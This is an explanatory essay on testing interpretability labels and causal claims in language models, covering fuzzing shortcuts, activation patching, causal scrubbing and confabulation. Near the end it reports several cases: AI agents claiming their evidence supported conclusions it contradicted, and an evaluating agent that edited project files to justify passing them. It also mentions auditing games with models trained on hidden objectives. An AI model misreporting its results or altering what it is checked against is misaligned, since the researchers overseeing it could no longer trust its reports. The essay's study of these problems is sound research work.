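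| 20 activating passages | 5 other passages | Balanced accuracy of the label |
|---|---|---|
| All about coffee | About unrelated things | ½ × (20/20 + 5/5) = 1 |
| 16 about coffee, 4 about coffins | About unrelated things | ½ × (16/20 + 5/5) = 0.9 |
| 16 about coffee, 4 about coffins | About espresso, without the letters "coff" | ½ × (16/20 + 0/5) = 0.4 |

The same wrong label can get a perfect score or do worse than guessing, depending on which passages the test includes. Researchers rarely include passages like the ones about espresso, but McCann has proposed a discrimination score that would use text chosen to separate a feature from its closest neighbours.

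Each kind of score also has a weakness. A label can score well on detection by naming the subject of a passage, even if it is wrong about which word activates the feature. A label can score well on fuzzing by naming the right tokens, even if it leaves out the context in which they activate the feature, especially if the tokens are common. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few passages, many of them top-activating examples, and learn little about weaker activity.

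Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well the labels of 81 features fitted various passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (a correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This suggests that labels with high scores tend to be ones people consider good. But people who read only passages about coffee would also rate "mentions of coffee" highly, even if that label were wrong.

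Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score four things separately:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Does new text written to fit the label activate the feature? |
| Responsiveness | Does existing text that fits the label activate the feature more than text that doesn't? |
| Purity | Is the feature strongly active only on text that fits the label? |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activity make the model write about what the label describes? |

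One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "she has three wins under her belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the passages that activated the feature did mention belts. Its clarity score was low because someone asked to write about belts will usually write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

A label that scores well on one measure may not score well on another. Puri and colleagues tested labels that other researchers had produced for neurons in a Llama model. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Puri and colleagues also wrote their own labels for the same neurons, which scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to the other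 researchers having trained their labelling model on labels optimised for simulation.

### Scoring well without the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scorer needed the label to get it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. Across 1,001 tests of 500 random features in GPT-2 small, the language models acting as scorers had a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked tokens, without using the labels or the text, reached 0.969.

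The rule works because of how the software marks tokens. In an activating passage, it marks the tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its highest activity in that passage. The other passages have no active tokens, so the software chooses some to mark, as many as are active in the average activating passage, including barely active ones. Passages that don't activate the feature therefore get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In one test of feature 24047, every activating passage had one mark and every other passage had two, so counting marks classified all 25 passages correctly.

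The counting rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the non-activating passages. Chen then tried a rule that uses only the marks in the test and gives a "yes" for any passage with fewer marks than the highest count. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, then preregistered a test of it on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a much smaller set of 27 tests from a Gemma model. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them with a published version of the software. The reconstruction reproduced the order of the passages in all 2,030 stored tests, which is good evidence that it was right.

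The scorers were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage marks with the same distribution, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. That model had apparently been doing the task properly, though nobody could have known this from the original score.

Chen also built a test without these clues, using passages cut at random places from ordinary web text. A commercial model called Jev used the labels of 49 features to predict their activity. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it was given the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels between features. For a small open Llama model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

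As with GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the drop after shuffling suggests that these labels as a set depended on the evidence, though some may still have been confabulated.

Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that any rule can get on the same test without the label. The score should count as evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > best score without a label ≥ score with a shuffled label

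By this standard, a fuzzing score of 0.838 on the stored tests is little evidence about the labels. Chen cautions that this doesn't show published rankings of features or methods to be wrong, because a flaw that raises every score equally leaves the order unchanged. In a preregistered test, Chen didn't find that clues in the stored passages changed how Jev's scores ranked features, but the test may not be sensitive enough. When Chen planted an artificial clue in the passages for half of the features, the test didn't detect a problem in any of 200 attempts, partly because the clue hardly changed the ranking. So the rankings may be right, but these results can't confirm it.

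### Changing what the network does

Explanation scores mostly concern when a feature responds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against two further inferences. One is that a network uses the information it contains. The other is that a component that affects the output does the job researchers credit it with. Ablation and steering help test whether the network uses the information, but they often don't establish whether the component does that job.

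Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to have disturbed other regions that depend on this one's signals, making it look more essential than it was. In language models, ablation can instead make an attention head look less important than it is, because later components may partly make up for its loss.

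To test a label against a feature's effects, Paulo and colleagues steer the feature and measure how much more likely a language model considers the label after reading the result:

intervention score = average of [ log *P*(label | steered text) − log *P*(label | ordinary text) ]

One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A label based on its top-activating examples would probably score badly, even though the feature's effect is easy to describe. On average, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores.

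This score can mislead if the steering is too strong, because almost any model's output becomes easy to describe when researchers steer it hard enough. For example, the model may repeat "reputation" endlessly. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, measured by how much the steering changes the model's predictions. They also check that real labels score higher than randomly assigned ones.

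### Three neurons and a misleading patch

An intervention can even have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three neurons that outputs whatever number it receives. Given *x*, it sets the neurons to (*x*, 0, *x*) and calculates

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

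Only neuron 3 carries *x* to the output. Neuron 1 also contains *x* but isn't connected to the output, and neuron 2 is strongly connected to the output but is always zero.

A researcher might suspect that *x* is represented by a direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces its activity along that direction with the activity from a run on 5. In general, if *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p*₅ and *p*₁ are how far the activity extends along *v* in the two runs, then

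patched activity = activity for 1 + (*p*₅ − *p*₁) × *v*

Here this adds 2 to neuron 1 and 2 to neuron 2:

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as the researcher predicted, but neuron 3 doesn't change. The patch uses the information in neuron 1 to switch on neuron 2, which is never active when the network runs normally.

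In a network this simple, the distinction between a real and an illusory direction is partly artificial, because describing the network's activity with different axes could reverse their roles. Makelov and colleagues argue that this applies less to real models. They studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, and searched one layer for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the entire layer instead increased the preference by 8%.

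They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, much like taking neuron 1 out of the toy example. The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction that they believe the model really uses, in the stream of activity that all the layers share, the same check only reduced the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

Researchers who trust a misleading patch have usually made an honest error, since they would have said something else if the patch had failed. But a computer search for a direction that works may rarely come up empty. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in most layers of this type that lie between two parts of a model that exchange information. A researcher who finds a direction in one of these layers and concludes that the layer carries the information would probably have concluded the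 same about a layer that plays no part in the task.

### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually tests one component at a time. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test an explanation of a whole behaviour. Researchers write the explanation as a diagram of what each part computes and which inputs it needs. A program then makes all the replacements that should not hurt performance if the explanation is right, and measures how well the network still performs.

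A researcher studying a network that receives three numbers might think that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second number is greater than 3, and part D checks whether either answer is yes, while the third number and part C don't matter. If so, part A's activity for the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activity for (8, 0, 4), because both start with a number greater than 3. Part C's activity should be interchangeable with its activity for any other input. But if part A checks whether the first number is greater than 6, swapping its activity between (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) changes its answer, and the network's performance will probably fall.

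Redwood Research replaces the activity of part of a network with that part's activity on other inputs, instead of setting it to zero. If the activity normally varies between 90 and 110, setting it to zero may make the rest of the network fail, even if the variation doesn't matter. Activity from another input has a normal size but no connection to the current question.

Vague accounts pass this test easily. If the diagram treats a network as a single part that sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting method the network uses. In a reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a reader notes that a more detailed diagram can fail. If it lists the steps of one sorting method and the network uses another, the replacements will make the network perform worse. A pass is stronger evidence for a detailed account than for a vague one.

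Averages can also hide a wrong explanation. Suppose a network is meant to follow the corridor light rule but only copies the left switch, so it is right half the time. Someone thinks it copies the right switch. If that were true, the left switch wouldn't matter, so the program replaces its setting at random. The network's answers become random too, but they are still right half the time, so the average doesn't change. Checking each input separately would expose the mistake, because the network used to get two of the four inputs right every time and the other two wrong, and now it gets each of the four right half the time.

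### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can find out how reliable these tests are by applying them to networks with planted mechanisms. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six circuits from the research literature, including synthetic ones whose workings are already known. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they matched the full model. A researcher who had explained the purpose of every connection in those two circuits would have included some that the circuits hardly need.

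In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it and have to write the whole account themselves. The AI agents that looked for deliberately planted flaws with the help of text translated from activations had a similar task.

Winning doesn't prove that the feature labels helped, because a team may discover the objective by questioning the model or reading its training data, then look for features that fit what it already knows. The organisers could check whether the labels helped by secretly giving some teams shuffled ones. If those teams win as often as the others and describe equally convincing features, the labels contributed nothing.

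The organisers could also include models with no hidden objective, as a counterpart to null networks, to see how often teams report one anyway.

### Rerunning thirty projects

Even a well-designed test is useless if whoever writes the conclusion ignores the result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns the code of interpretability projects, compares the results with the written conclusions, and checks whether the findings extend to new examples or models. They used it on 30 projects, 20 carried out by AI agents and 10 by people. Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects by hand with the same checklists.

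The human reviewers found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and 51 that the reviewers had missed. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, often a mundane one like a missing software package.

A few of the problems come very close to confabulation. In one project, an AI agent had to replicate the Mary-and-John circuit. The circuit it found retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than retaining nothing, yet the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents in such cases remember published findings from their training. If so, this agent would probably have written the same conclusion whatever its experiments showed. In another project, an agent claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random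 components.

The figure of 51 makes the human reviewers look worse than they were. The evaluating agent examined each project three times, and a problem counted if it appeared in any attempt, while only one person reviewed each project. Some of the extra problems were differences of interpretation, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. In early trials, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify passing it. The human reviewers also noticed problems that the agent missed, such as a project that presented an effect of +0.13 as a general result when it came from a single translation task.

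The best argument for rerunning projects is that the evaluating agent agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time when it could just read the report or the files.

### A machine's label in a person's account

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones, and estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200. Few people could read the snippets for that many features, so researchers often start with the machine-written label and base their own account on it.

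A labelling model and a researcher can together produce a confabulated account even if neither would confabulate alone. A labelling model that must return a phrase may write "apologies" for almost any set of customer-service emails, and it has no belief about where the phrase came from. A researcher then reads the label and reports that a model gave someone a refund because its "apologies" feature was active. The researcher sincerely believes this and presents it as based on evidence, without knowing that the label would have been the same for other emails.

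Conversely, the label may be accurate and carefully tested, but the researcher might have told the same story about the refund if the label had been "anger" or "politeness". A high explanation score for "apologies" is not evidence for that story.

The labelling model and the person who interprets its labels therefore need separate tests. Researchers can test the labelling model by changing the snippets it is given. To test the person's account, they can ask two groups of people to explain the same model response. One group gets the labels of the features that were active, and the other gets labels from an unrelated response. If both groups write similar accounts with the same confidence, they are relying on common sense rather than the labels to explain the response.

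It also helps to have a different model, or a person, score the labels, because a model that misreads snippets when writing a label may misread similar passages the same way when testing it.

### Which tests can detect confabulation

Most tests of labels can't detect any of the four conditions for confabulation (the narrator is sincere, claims to rely on evidence, is insensitive to it and doesn't realise this), because they only compare the account with the network. The table ranks the tests by how much they can reveal about the narrator, starting with the most informative:

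| Test | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Swapping the examples behind a finished label, then asking what in them suggested it | That the narrator doesn't know where the label came from |
| Changing the snippets or results before the narrator writes anything | Insensitivity to evidence, in a label or a whole account |
| Auditing games that include models with nothing hidden | Insensitivity to evidence, in a whole account |
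| Shuffling labels between features and comparing scores | Insensitivity to evidence, in a large set of labels |
| Rerunning a project and comparing its results with its conclusions | Conclusions that contradict their evidence, which suggests insensitivity |
| Ablation, steering, patching and causal scrubbing | False claims about causes, but none of the four conditions |
| Explanation scores for real labels only | False or vague labels, but none of the four conditions |

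The order would be almost the reverse for someone who only wants to know whether one label is true. For researchers who want to learn about both, shuffling labels is probably the most useful test for the effort, because it needs no volunteers or deception and takes only twice as much work as an ordinary score.

A paper usually makes clear whether researchers are presenting an account as based on evidence. It is harder to test whether they believe the account, and none of the methods in the table can establish that. One option is to ask them to bet on the result of a new test before anyone runs it. Someone who publishes a confident label but won't bet on it may be less confident than they claim.
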